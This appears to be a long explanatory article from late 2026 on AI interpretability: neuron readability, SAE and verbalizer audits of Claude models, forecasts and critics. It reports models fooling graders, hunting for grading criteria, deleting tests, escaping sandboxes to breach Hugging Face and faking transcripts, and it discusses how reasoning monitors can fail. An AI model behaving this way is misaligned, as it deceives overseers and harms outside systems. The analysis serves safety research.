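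The verbalizer added more in a case where the model did not state its reasons. The model was told not to use macros in a spreadsheet task, but it used them and then defined an unused variable stating that it had not. The code alone looked suspicious, but the model's text never mentioned a grader. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned one repeatedly and described the variable as a way to fool it. In a similar case, where the model deleted a test file, SAEs showed no sign of reasoning about graders. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and attributed the discrepancy to the SAEs, which may have been too small to learn the right feature. Given the Qwen result, it would be safer to treat the verbalizer's description as a lead to check.

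Interpretability probably saved the most effort in routine monitoring. During training, Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts and flagged those in which a feature for a concept such as deception or reward hacking was in the top 1% of its usual range. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded the harmless ones, such as stories about deceptive characters, and staff read the worst of the rest. The system caught the model searching for files that contained its grading criteria and getting around browser restrictions to run commands.

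Anthropic says it fixed some of the training problems found this way, and that it never trained the model directly on the features, which avoids the risk of making them unreliable. Interpretability was therefore of practical use on a frontier model and affected its training. However, there is no comparison with an AI monitor that reads only the transcripts, which might have flagged the same episodes.

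Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, a later model, still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal, and that its internals indicate that it is aware these actions are transgressive.

Interpretability was least helpful in explaining where the behaviour came from. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview before and after its later stages of training and found that cheating on tasks and overeagerness had increased. The researchers struggled to trace the change to particular features, partly because the same feature could have different effects at different points in training. In some cases they used a simpler method, searching the training data for key phrases and commands from the incidents, and found examples that had reinforced the same behaviour.

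## The 2026 claim that neurons are already readable

Anthropic's auditors read Claude through SAE features, verbalizers and the J-lens partly because most of the field had decided that individual neurons were too tangled to read directly. Nick Cammarata helped persuade people of this while at OpenAI. On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, now at Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that he and others had misread the evidence. He calls it a working hypothesis. Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, published a technical companion on 10 November.

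If neurons are already readable, interpretability research could become much faster. Researchers who use SAEs first have to train a second network, then work out how far to trust it. With readable neurons, they could start experimenting on the model straight away.

### Cats, cars and a V shape

The older view came largely from InceptionV1, an image classifier that was the standard test case for early interpretability researchers. It contained the neuron that responds to both cats and cars, which superposition seemed to explain. If a network overlaps unrelated concepts to save space, the concepts that share a neuron are grouped almost arbitrarily, so a researcher who knows one concept a neuron responds to can infer almost nothing about the others.

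The best evidence for superposition was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit with the right structure. He thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

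The two explanations predict different things about small networks. If networks pack concepts arbitrarily, a smaller network should have stranger mixtures of concepts in each neuron. Cammarata trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the small ones had coarser concepts instead. One neuron in a small network might cover many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for specific cars. This is good evidence against arbitrary packing because the experiment could have found stranger mixtures in the small networks.

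Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer. Cammarata kept the size and training data the same but added architectural changes that people have since adopted to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the improved network's last layer are easy to interpret. He attributes the earlier result to design problems that made the later layers overflow, and to weak tools that made the neurons look less interpretable than they were.

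An image classifier, however, is a favourable case for finding readable neurons. Its last layer feeds directly into a list of object categories, so training pushes it strongly towards developing neurons for recognisable objects. A language model has no such list, and has to keep track of grammar, facts, tone and plans as well as objects.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which, during training, a neuron comes to detect new patterns related to ones it already detects. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then also detected "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might think it detected two unrelated things.

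This explanation could be too flexible, because a short chain of associations can connect almost any two things. Researchers can test it by saving copies of the network during training and checking whether the intermediate steps occurred. Cammarata followed the hardest-to-interpret neurons he could find in a retrained copy of the original InceptionV1, and saw them start responding to things related to what they already responded to. A stricter test would have people predict what a neuron will respond to next before looking.

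### From 1.7% to 90%

Modern language models use a more elaborate neuron than the simple kind that sets negative sums to zero. In the common design, called SwiGLU, the activation a is a product of two parts:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z σ(z)

Here x is the list of incoming numbers, and g and u are two sets of weights. If g·x is 3, the gate SiLU(g·x) is 2.86, so the activation a is 5.7 when u·x is 2 and −5.7 when u·x is −2. If g·x is −3, the gate is only −0.14, so a is small in both cases. The neuron multiplies a by a fixed list of numbers w and adds the result to the token's activations. A large positive a therefore adds w, scaled by a's size, and a large negative a subtracts it. Adding and subtracting w can serve different functions, so Cammarata counts the two signs separately and calls them poles.

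In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models as large as Kimi K3.

These numbers are very surprising next to two studies from 2023. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron scored zero. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI used a language model to write descriptions of neurons, and found about 1.7% of the neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

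Part of the difference comes from how many weak activations a researcher includes. One neuron in Cammarata's audit responds to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is active on 1,000 tokens. The strongest 50 concern the Titanic, the next 150 concern other voyages, and the last 800 concern old technology. A researcher would find one topic in the top 5% of activations, two related topics in the top 20%, and three in the full set.

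How readable a neuron appears also depends on the tool used to study it. The same neuron seemed to have unrelated functions until the researchers noticed that it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Their tool had missed this because it used only earlier text as context.

Nobody has applied one test to both the old models and the new ones, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from thresholds, tools or the models. But changing the threshold within the Qwen audit seems to shift the result by only several percentage points. When Cammarata looked more closely at strong activations in small samples, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, which matches the sum of the 90% and 7%. The difference in what the two projects measured is much bigger. The OpenAI project scored its descriptions on something closer to token-by-token prediction, and a neuron can have one main job and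 still be hard to predict that way. The jump from 1.7% to 90% therefore doesn't show a 50-fold improvement in understanding.

Cammarata says the 90% figure is only a rough indication, and that he put it back after early reviewers felt lost without a number. The pseudonymous group inneratom-ai plans to test the claim with its own labelling study.

### Most activations are small

The November paper studies a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero on every token, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. They conclude that a neuron has most of its effect when it is strongly active, roughly in the top and bottom 3% of its range.

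Goodfire's researchers call the effect on the model's abilities modest, but a 2.9% increase in loss is not negligible by the standards of model design. The best of the Qwen team's attention gates lowered the loss by about 2.5% in the team's main comparison. Goodfire's paper also reports that bringing back one class of weak activations restored the model's reasoning, so removing weak activations apparently damaged reasoning more than the average loss suggests.

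Outsiders have already tested how far the result extends. inneratom-ai took 23 open models, allowed each the same 2.9% rise in loss, and measured how many neurons it had to keep on each token. In all four families of dense models (those without separate experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons still rose, because the networks grew faster than the share shrank:

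| Family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The number of neurons matters more than the share for someone who wants to read a model. A person who spent one minute on each of the 286,000 neurons would need more than two working years for a single token. Explanations of one narrow behaviour can involve far fewer neurons. Arora and colleagues had already shown that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE features, and had built a method for tracing circuits through those neurons.

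inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's 7.8% depends on what it leaves out. The model has one more expert that processes every token, and Goodfire did not prune it. Counting that expert, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if all of them are ranked together.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly computer code to one expert, a neuron there can seem to specialise in code because it rarely receives anything else. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model Goodfire used, where the router's choices depend much less on which token it is handling.

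### What a neuron does, and when it fires

Tigges and colleagues judge a neuron by its function, whereas researchers used to judge it by the texts that activate it. They trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, then group these pathways into what they call modes. Most neurons have either a single mode or one with far more causal influence than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic, but say these have only a few modes.

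*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in Anthropic's fellowship programme, gives a good example of why a neuron's function matters. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on questions about the authorship of a Gospel. The topics seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron contributes the word "John". An earlier automated description, based on when the neuron activates, did not mention John.

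They used the J-lens to read the neurons' outputs, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning. Facts were more spread out, and it usually took changes to many neurons to make the model get one wrong, but those neurons generally represented something related to the fact.

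This is useful support from outside Goodfire, but it addresses a narrower question than Cammarata's. A neuron could contribute one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another, without ever contributing both at once. The J-lens also captures only a small part of what activations contain, so it might miss a second concept that is present.

### Descriptions written by agents

Nobody could describe millions of neurons by hand. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write short descriptions of what they found. They then gave each description to a judge model and tested whether it was good enough to do three things:

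- **Detection.** The judge had to say whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the alternative was random text. It was right 95% of the time.
- **Simulation.** The judge estimated the neuron's activation token by token in passages where it was strongly active. Replacing the real activations with these estimates undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that any such replacement could undo.
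- **Writing.** The judge used the description to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is the easiest of these to overrate. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron fires strongly. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so 98% of its flags would be wrong. Random text also makes the test easy. The description "American states" might separate Colorado passages from random ones nearly as well as the correct description, much as the cat probe worked until it was tested on a chair.

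A vague description is less likely to pass the simulation test, because the judge has to predict the activation strength correctly at each token. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible simulation could undo 0.008 of that rise, the descriptions would undo about 0.006. But the test covers strong activations, where Tigges and colleagues say their descriptions are most precise. It provides less evidence about weak activations, which together account for the 2.9% rise in loss.

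The writing test is the most impressive because it goes beyond previously collected text. It shows that the judge can find some inputs that work, but not that it can identify all of them, as someone looking for a dangerous behaviour would usually need to do.

### Enthusiasts and critics

The essay got far more attention than interpretability research usually does. Sam Altman praised it, according to *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026), and a well-known OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". One commenter joked that even Eliezer Yudkowsky, a famous pessimist about AI, would have to lower his estimate of the chance of disaster. Altman's interest was also commercial. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Cammarata's work particularly interested him during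 OpenAI's talks with Goodfire. A way to see what AI agents were doing would have been welcome from anyone, because agents had been escaping their restrictions all summer.

Chris Potts of Stanford had defended interpretability against its sceptics a year earlier, but *Media Monitor* reports that he considered the essay little more than a hunch and thought it made none of the underlying problems easier. The first criticism was fair for the language-model part in October, when the main evidence was a preliminary audit with an adjustable threshold. Tigges and colleagues have since supplied measurements. The second criticism is harder to answer, because a list of what neurons respond to does not by itself explain how a model writes a proof or comes to deceive someone.

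Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure measures something different from Cammarata's 90%, which is thousands of times larger. Cammarata counts neurons whose main job he can name, while Hilton is talking about how the model works, which includes how the neurons combine.

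Both could be roughly right. The 286,000 neurons that matter on one token in the largest Gemma 3 model can form about 41 billion pairs. Most pairs don't interact in any important way, but somebody has to find the ones that do, and then the larger groups. Errors also compound. If an explanation relies on 20 labels and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only 36%. Hilton's figure is still a judgement, not a measurement, because there is no agreed unit for a model's inner workings.

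Neel Nanda thinks Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely. According to *Media Monitor*, Nanda finds the work interesting but does not think it changes the big picture much. His team at Google DeepMind had already found SAEs less useful than simple probes, so a replacement for SAEs that needs less compute would matter little to the team unless neurons also beat the probes, and neither Goodfire work settles whether they do.

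Cammarata has accepted part of the criticism, acknowledging that some people had taken his claims too far and that he was not offering a full solution. He also conceded that it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter, which removes most of his disagreement with Hilton.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes a different objection. Safety researchers want interpretability to warn them about behaviour that nobody has seen before, so an explanation has to make correct predictions in unfamiliar situations. The author suggests asking whether it says more about what the model will do than simply reading the prompt would. By this standard, results on ordinary text are weak evidence. The post, which praises Goodfire's work, lists harder material:

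- patterns that the model can only learn from the prompt itself, such as the rules of a randomly generated environment
- nonsense made of random words
- rare tokens and phrases known to make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that training has given special weight
- jailbreaks and malicious requests

Any laboratory with an open-weight model could run these tests. They would be especially informative for neurons with one dominant mode, because a jailbreak might activate a mode that rarely appears in ordinary text.

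### How fast agents could make interpretability

Cammarata wants interpretability to become what he calls normal science, with AI agents testing explanations at a scale no human team could match. The case for a speedup is that many agents can work in parallel. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. At five minutes per neuron, one person would need 55 working years to describe them all, even without describing each neuron's two poles separately. A thousand agents working at the same speed around the clock would need less than five days.

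Agents can also use simulation to test their descriptions quickly, see where they fail and try again, with no human involved. If Cammarata is right, the next model needs no new SAE, so the same agents could start on it as soon as its weights exist.

Agents can check on their own whether a description predicts activations, but people still have to decide whether it means what they think it means. If the model that writes the descriptions and the model that judges them share a misunderstanding, a description can get an excellent score and still mislead a human reader. Something like this happened with the natural language autoencoder that reconstructed activations accurately from implausible statements. Goodfire's method is less prone to this problem because it does not train the two models together to pass messages to each other. Writing new text for the neuron also tests the description against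 the network itself.

A person who spent five minutes checking each of 1,000 randomly chosen neurons would finish in about two weeks, and could estimate the share of correct descriptions to within about two percentage points. Random sampling is much less useful for finding rare errors. If 100 of the 1.3 million descriptions were dangerously wrong, that sample would miss all of them 93% of the time. An auditor could instead concentrate on neurons that seem related to deception or hacking, but would have to rely on the same descriptions, which might be wrong, to choose them.

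Better descriptions also help only if an auditor can use them. In the *AuditBench* experiments, the agent sometimes had a good clue from SAE features but could not work out what it implied, so faster labelling would not have helped. The benchmark would be easy to rerun with a more capable agent and with neuron descriptions in place of SAE features.

### From reading networks to redesigning them

An AI system that can work out what every part of a network does may also see how to build a better one. This extends Nate Soares's worry about successful interpretability from human researchers to AI systems. The system could find wasted capacity, propose a new design, train it, study the result and start again. If each new network were also better at studying networks, every cycle could make the next one more effective. GPT-6 Astra's edits to a small Qwen model show that AI systems can already attempt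 one step of this cycle.

Even if 92% of the expert activations hardly matter, as Goodfire's pruning result suggests, skipping them would save at most 31% of the experts' computation. A SwiGLU neuron involves three calculations of about equal size: the gate, the part that multiplies it, and the output. The model has to do the first two to find out which activations are weak, so it can skip only the third, for 92.2% of neurons. Graphics chips are also bad at skipping a different scattered set of neurons for every token, and the loss still goes up by 2.9%. A way to predict which neurons will matter using little computation could save more, but finding one is an ordinary engineering problem, and labels for the neurons may not help.

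The usual reply to the larger worry is that people have to check the work, and their checking limits how fast research can go. If agents do 90% of a project 100 times as fast as people, and the other 10% is human checking at the old speed, the whole project runs about nine times as fast. However fast the agents become, it can't run more than ten times as fast. That is still a large speedup, so the reply is a better argument against a runaway process than against a large acceleration.

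It also assumes that developers will insist on human checking. They need it to know whether a network is honest, because no benchmark can settle that. They need it much less if they only want a network to run faster or score higher, since software can measure both without anyone understanding the design. Human checking could therefore slow the safety uses of automated interpretability more than the capability uses. The cost of training runs limits the capability uses. Developers have to test a new design at large scale, and reading neurons faster does not shorten that training run, although it might reduce the number of designs that need one.

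Checking the agents themselves is also getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A person supervising an AI interpretability researcher would increasingly need to examine its internals, probably with tools that other AI systems helped build.

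One solution would be to have weaker, trusted models do the reading. In *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, tsogt argues that this can work because different models tend to develop similar internal representations. If so, a weaker model could recognise most of what it found in a stronger one. The concepts it failed to recognise would be unique to the stronger model, and a supervisor would have particular reason to worry about those.

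## Public forecasts and how they have fared

Using weaker models to interpret a stronger one helps only if the interpretations are reliable by the time someone needs them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly that within 5–10 years interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models, which he called an "MRI for AI".

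### What Amodei expected, and when

The bet falls due between April 2030 and April 2035, and it assumed that the field would stay on its 2025 trajectory. The 2027 goal is softer. Amodei gave no odds of reaching it, and "by 2027" could mean the first day of the year or the last. He also listed benefits, mostly without dates:

| Expectation | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools reliably detect most model problems | 2027 (a goal) | Public results fall well short, with up to 13 months left |
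| An "MRI for AI" | 2030–2035 | Too early to score |
| Developers catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts | None | Partly met, in Anthropic's own audits |
| Developers might systematically block all jailbreaks | None | Not met; attackers have beaten probes for harmful requests |
| Models become usable where the law demands an explanation, as with mortgages | None | Cannot be scored |
| People learn biology from models of DNA and proteins | Already beginning in 2025 | Cannot be scored without a stated size |

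Amodei worried that the tools would arrive too late. He thought a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, three to nine years before his dates for the MRI. He proposed closing the gap by putting more people on interpretability and restricting chip exports to China, so that democracies could use part of their lead to work on safety. But he expected export controls to provide a lead of only one or two years. By his estimates, closing most of the gap would require faster research or powerful AI arriving later than the earliest date he gave.

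The gap has not obviously shrunk. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes a November 2026 lecture in which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a real risk of broadly superhuman systems within about six months to two years. Even the end of that range is more than a year before the earliest date for the MRI.

Amodei's confidence came partly from the more than 30 million features Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case Anthropic had found about 3% of them at best. The count was also weaker evidence of progress than it seemed, because teams mapping the same model were getting different results by 2024–2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*. A feature labelled "God" might activate on any awe-inspiring passage, or on text with no logical connection to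 religion. A month before Amodei's essay came out, Google DeepMind reported that SAEs had performed worse than ordinary probes.

### How close the tools are to "most"

In Amodei's essay, a developer would scan a new model for tendencies to lie or seek power, for weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit, and for its cognitive strengths and weaknesses. The developer would then adjust the training and scan again, as a doctor might scan a patient before and after treatment. The essay does not specify what counts as a problem, how often a tool has to catch one, or how many false alarms are acceptable.

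The natural language autoencoder is the tool closest to this. Anthropic used it before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that it revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They checked these findings with independent methods. On a benchmark of deliberately misaligned models, agents with the tool could succeed without access to the training data. All three winning teams in the 2025 auditing game had such access.

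According to Noqta, the agents found the hidden motive 12–15% of the time, far short of "most". Repeating the audit might help. If each attempt had a 15% chance of success and the attempts were independent, there would be a 93% chance that at least one of 16 succeeded. But attempts by the same agent with the same tool tend to fail for the same reasons, and somebody would still have to tell the correct reports from the wrong ones.

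The tools are closer to meeting the goal for a single known problem. Goodfire's probes caught 56% of the trained Gemma model's hallucinations. A developer could assemble a set of such probes for lying, reward hacking and other known problems, and a generous judge might accept that as enough, even though the probes would not find unknown problems.

Amodei's hope of catching models "red-handed" has fared better. In 2025 he wrote that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world scenarios, so people were left arguing about theory. Anthropic's verbalizer has since described Claude Mythos Preview as trying to fool a grader in a task where the model's text never mentioned a grader. This is the kind of evidence he said was missing, though it is more a strong lead than proof because the verbalizer can invent details.

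### The sceptic's essay

The best-known case against such hopes is *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, August 2023), which argues that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability is probably better done without it. Charbel-Raphaël said he had erred towards overstatement to give readers precise claims to dispute, which also makes the essay unusually easy to check against later results.

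One claim Charbel-Raphaël disputed was that interpretability helps people foresee what future systems will do. Supporters cited induction heads as evidence that models can gain an ability suddenly. He replied that researchers learned this from ordinary measurements, by tracking the loss and testing whether models could copy random sequences, and that interpretability added only that certain heads appeared at the same time. In his view, researchers usually noticed a phenomenon first and explained it afterwards.

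He was most pessimistic about detecting deception. He cited Evan Hubinger's list of eight levels of interpretability, in which only the top two offered some means of combating deception, and judged that the field had reached level two. He also cited Hubinger's point that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception. Just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what it would do in a jungle, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan to do so, and may still seize it when the chance comes. This is a serious problem for the MRI analogy, because even a perfect scan cannot reveal a plan that does not exist yet.

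*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* also rejects what it calls enumerative safety, which means listing all of a model's features and looking for the dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns may mean that a model is dangerous, or only that it can recognise a gun. Anthropic's steering experiments on Mythos Preview later supported this objection, since strengthening such a feature sometimes made a bad action more likely and sometimes less likely.

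Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, strongly disagreed with the essay's whole approach. He wrote that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo could hardly have justified astronomy by its practical benefits. He thought alignment researchers too often reasoned backwards from the outcome they wanted instead of following promising evidence. He agreed, though, that too many junior researchers were probably working on interpretability. His argument is a good reason not to abandon a young field, but it can't be used to tell when a field has had long enough, because he would expect a lack of applications whether or not the field was going to succeed.

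### How he marked his own work

In early 2025 Charbel-Raphaël reviewed each claim in the essay and gave a range for the probability that he had been right. The last column of the table shows what has happened since.

| Claim from 2023 | Chance he had been right | Evidence since |
|---|---|---|
| Most goals are easier to reach without interpretability | 30–70% | Mixed: black-box tools won on *AuditBench*, but probes chose better notes than Gemma's own grades did |
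| Interpretability does not predict future systems well | Over 90% | Mostly holds: persona vectors forecast the effect of training data, which is a narrower task |
| Auditing for deception is out of reach | 30–70% | Too strong, given the audits of Claude |
| Reverse engineering has no clear way forward | Over 90% | Holds for large models, though Cammarata disputes the outlook |
| Useful findings will be too dangerous to publish | Under 10% | Wrong so far: companies still publish them |
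| Models will probably reason in English | 70–90% | Weaker, because newer models solve more without writing it down |

He had become more optimistic overall, mainly because SAEs had worked better than he expected. Friends of his had tried the general idea earlier without success. He still saw large gaps. One was that an SAE that accounts for only 65% of the variation in a model's activations would give a very poor reconstruction of the model. He also conceded that he should have been more charitable about the indirect value of understanding how models work, a point close to Ngo's.

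Whether his main claim has held up depends on what counts as interpretability. He wrote that he could not name one mechanistic technique that beat classical methods on a realistic task. But in the same review he praised simple probes that caught models with hidden triggers, and said he was very surprised at how well they generalised. He also cited a report from Sieve in which SAE-based steering corrected a model on prompts of more than 10,000 tokens, where the model tended to ignore written instructions. Someone who counts probes as interpretability would say his claim was already failing in early 2025, while someone who counts only reverse engineering would say it was holding up then and still is.

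In 2023 he remarked in passing that if DeepMind announced it had discovered deception in a GPT model, it would most likely have done so with ordinary prompting. That has held up well. Researchers have mostly learned of the incidents of 2026 from what models did and wrote. When they used the models' internals at all, it was to work out why the models had behaved that way.

### Chess, DNA and proteins

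He also criticized "microscope AI", Chris Olah's idea that people could learn about the world by training a model and studying its internals, without ever letting it act. The best evidence that this can work comes from chess. Schut and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the game by playing against itself. They extracted concepts that were new to people and useful in play from the program's internals, then taught them to grandmasters.

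Charbel-Raphaël quotes the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper, who thought this paper might be the most impressive interpretability research to date because improving experts' play may have been hard to achieve another way. Charbel-Raphaël called the paper very cool but was less impressed by its implications. He saw it as detailed analysis of behaviour, guided by a look at the internals. He expected future general-purpose models to make the method obsolete because they could explain such concepts to a student.

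That objection holds only once a model that can talk also plays better than the specialist program. AlphaZero has no language, so people can't ask it to teach them. Many scientific models also lack language, including those that predict DNA and protein sequences. Amodei wrote in 2025 that these models' predictions gave people little biological insight, and that papers from the previous few months had made it clear that interpretability could help, though he did not say how much.

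Chess is also close to the easiest possible case. The program was already better than any human, so a new concept in it was probably sound, and a player can test the concept in a game within hours. A pattern inside a protein model might reflect real biology or the selection of proteins in the training data, and it takes laboratory work to tell which. A fair score for this forecast would count experimentally confirmed findings that people reached sooner by studying a model's internals than they would have by studying its predictions.

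### Potts's missing success story

In 2025 the debate shifted from what interpretability might do to what it had done. Hendrycks and Hiscott judged from the record so far that the field had failed. That August, Potts wrote a reply to sceptics in general for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised.

Some sceptics hold that an explanation of a complex system must be about as complex as the system itself, so an accurate account of a large model would be useless to a human reader. Potts answers that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not been deterred from studying. This shows that researchers have unusually good access to the networks, but not that the explanations will be short, which was the sceptics' concern.

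Potts is more persuasive on whether interpretability improves models. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see which parts of an image a classifier relied on, and used it to find a classifier that led the field. Potts also responds to the bitter lesson, using the example of how transformers track word position. Early transformers numbered each position in the text from the start. Researchers studied the limits of this method and what the models had learned, and found schemes that helped make very long contexts possible. Those schemes added no human knowledge about language, so the bitter lesson doesn't apply to them. Like the work on attention sinks, which Potts also cites, this research counts as interpretability only under a broad definition, and he acknowledges that he is using one.

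Potts conceded the point on safety. His example was the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later training and the system prompt. As far as was publicly known, nobody had found a circuit behind the problem or spotted it early in the model's activations. Potts wrote that he would have been convinced if interpretability had played a meaningful part, but he had no success story to offer.

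He could now offer an imperfect one. Steering revealed misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had not shown up in its test scores, and feature-based monitoring of Mythos Preview led Anthropic to fix some faults in training. In both cases interpretability meets the standard of playing a meaningful part in a real safety problem, though neither case shows that it was necessary. Hendrycks and Hiscott could also reply that finding a direction that changes a behaviour does not explain the behaviour.

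Potts also said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would put most of his near-term effort into adversarial testing by large teams of people and AI systems. He would also invest seriously in interpretability over the long term, to prepare for when those tests began to fail. They may have begun to fail sooner than he expected.

### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

By December 2026 the laboratory that had set the 2027 goal was no longer organising its work mainly around full understanding. Lindsey attributes the change to demand for investigations into models' behaviour. Models have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions their instructions did not allow. Someone has to find out why and explain it in terms the public can follow. The answer often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which details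 of the situation drove its decision. The team has published two such investigations, one on recent cybersecurity incidents and one on an incident during cyber testing with the UK's AI Security Institute.

The other reason is that written reasoning is becoming less informative, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. The team now focuses on monitoring for misbehaviour that a model does not mention and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

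Lindsey's reasons for the new priorities are mostly about urgent work that has to be done now, so they don't amount to an admission that the 2025 forecasts were wrong. Google DeepMind, by contrast, changed course a year earlier partly out of disappointment. Amodei had described the MRI in one passage as something that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model, and in another as a reliable way to diagnose problems. The new priorities make full understanding less likely but may help with diagnosis, which can be done without it.

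Lindsey's forecast of 6 to 18 months can be checked between June 2027 and June 2028. Because Anthropic publishes its investigations, outsiders will be able to count how many identified a cause and how many of those required examining the model's internals.

### If written reasoning becomes unreadable

Some researchers hope that interpretability could be used to monitor models if developers can no longer learn much from what the models write. An incident in July 2026 shows how much developers currently rely on that text. AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their restricted environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The monitor OpenAI now uses on written reasoning was not running at the time, but the company later said that the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

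Henry, a blogger who builds probes, describes the evidence investigators had afterwards. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to fake or delete their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found successful tampering, all of it small-scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed better attempts. It also had no way to query the main model involved. According to Henry, neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions interpretability.

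Two months later, readable reasoning itself seemed to be at risk. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains why a report about OpenAI's Astra model caused alarm. A transformer can do only a limited amount of computation before it has to produce a token, so it works through hard problems by writing out intermediate steps. The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, which passes activations through the same layers more than once. A 60-layer model that runs its layers twice does 120 layers of computation for each token, so it needs to write out fewer steps. Researchers call reasoning that never becomes readable text "neuralese".

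Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4 could not do much in one step, so a model of at most twice its depth should still have to write down a lot. Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence.

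None of these experts said that interpretability could replace written reasoning. Greenblatt's alarm suggests that he does not expect it to do so soon. In the update, Lindsey treats white-box monitoring as still needing to be improved, evaluated and deployed. Henry quotes Neel Nanda, who regards interpretability as one of several layers of defence. Nanda considers it worth having "so long as it has some signal and is de-correlated", meaning that it does not miss the same things as the other layers.

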